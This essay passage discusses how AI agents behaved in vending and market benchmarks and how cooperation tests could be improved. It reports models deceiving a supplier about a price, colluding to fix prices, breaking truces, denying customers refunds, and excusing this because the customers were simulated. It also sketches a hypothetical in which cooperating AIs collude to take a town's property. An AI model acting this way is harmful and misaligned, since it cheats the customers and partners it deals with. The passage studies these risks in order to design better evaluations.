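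Opus 5 treated neither its rivals nor its customers well. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games. Sol paid $655 and still won, so success did not require treating customers badly.

Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but did not become honest with everyone. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs describes a run in which the model paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 also refused customers refunds. A person who turned down thirty offers to fix prices would probably not cheat customers out of refunds, so the model seems to have learned a rule against price-fixing without the wider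 concern for customers that might lead a person to follow it.

These results may overstate how badly the models would treat real people. The Vending-Bench prompt told models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened less successful agents with shutdown. The models also often knew that the customers were simulated, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason for not paying them. But an owner who wants profits might well give similar instructions to an AI that buys electricity from a town.

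### What a cooperation score leaves out

Claude models cooperated more than any others in Affonso's games, and Claude sellers were among the most successful at keeping prices high in Lee's markets. The two studies used different models and different games, so this may be a coincidence. But a connection would not be surprising, because a seller that gives up a quick profit to keep a lasting arrangement with its rivals is doing what earns a high score in a prisoner's dilemma.

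A raid on the dam could have the same structure as a public goods game. Suppose ten AIs can each contribute 1 to a raid, and each unit contributed takes 5 of the town's property, which the ten share equally. Each AI gets back only half of its own contribution, so if all of them are selfish, none contributes and the town keeps its dam. If all of them cooperate, each receives 5 and the town loses 50. An experimenter who measured only the AIs' contributions would record this as full cooperation.

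A better test would include a third player whose money two AI models could agree to take. The experimenter would vary whether that player can refuse or retaliate, and whether it is presented as a person or another AI. A model that leaves the money alone only when the third player can fight back is responding to incentives. If it spares AIs that can't fight back but robs people who can't, it has a norm against theft that does not cover people.
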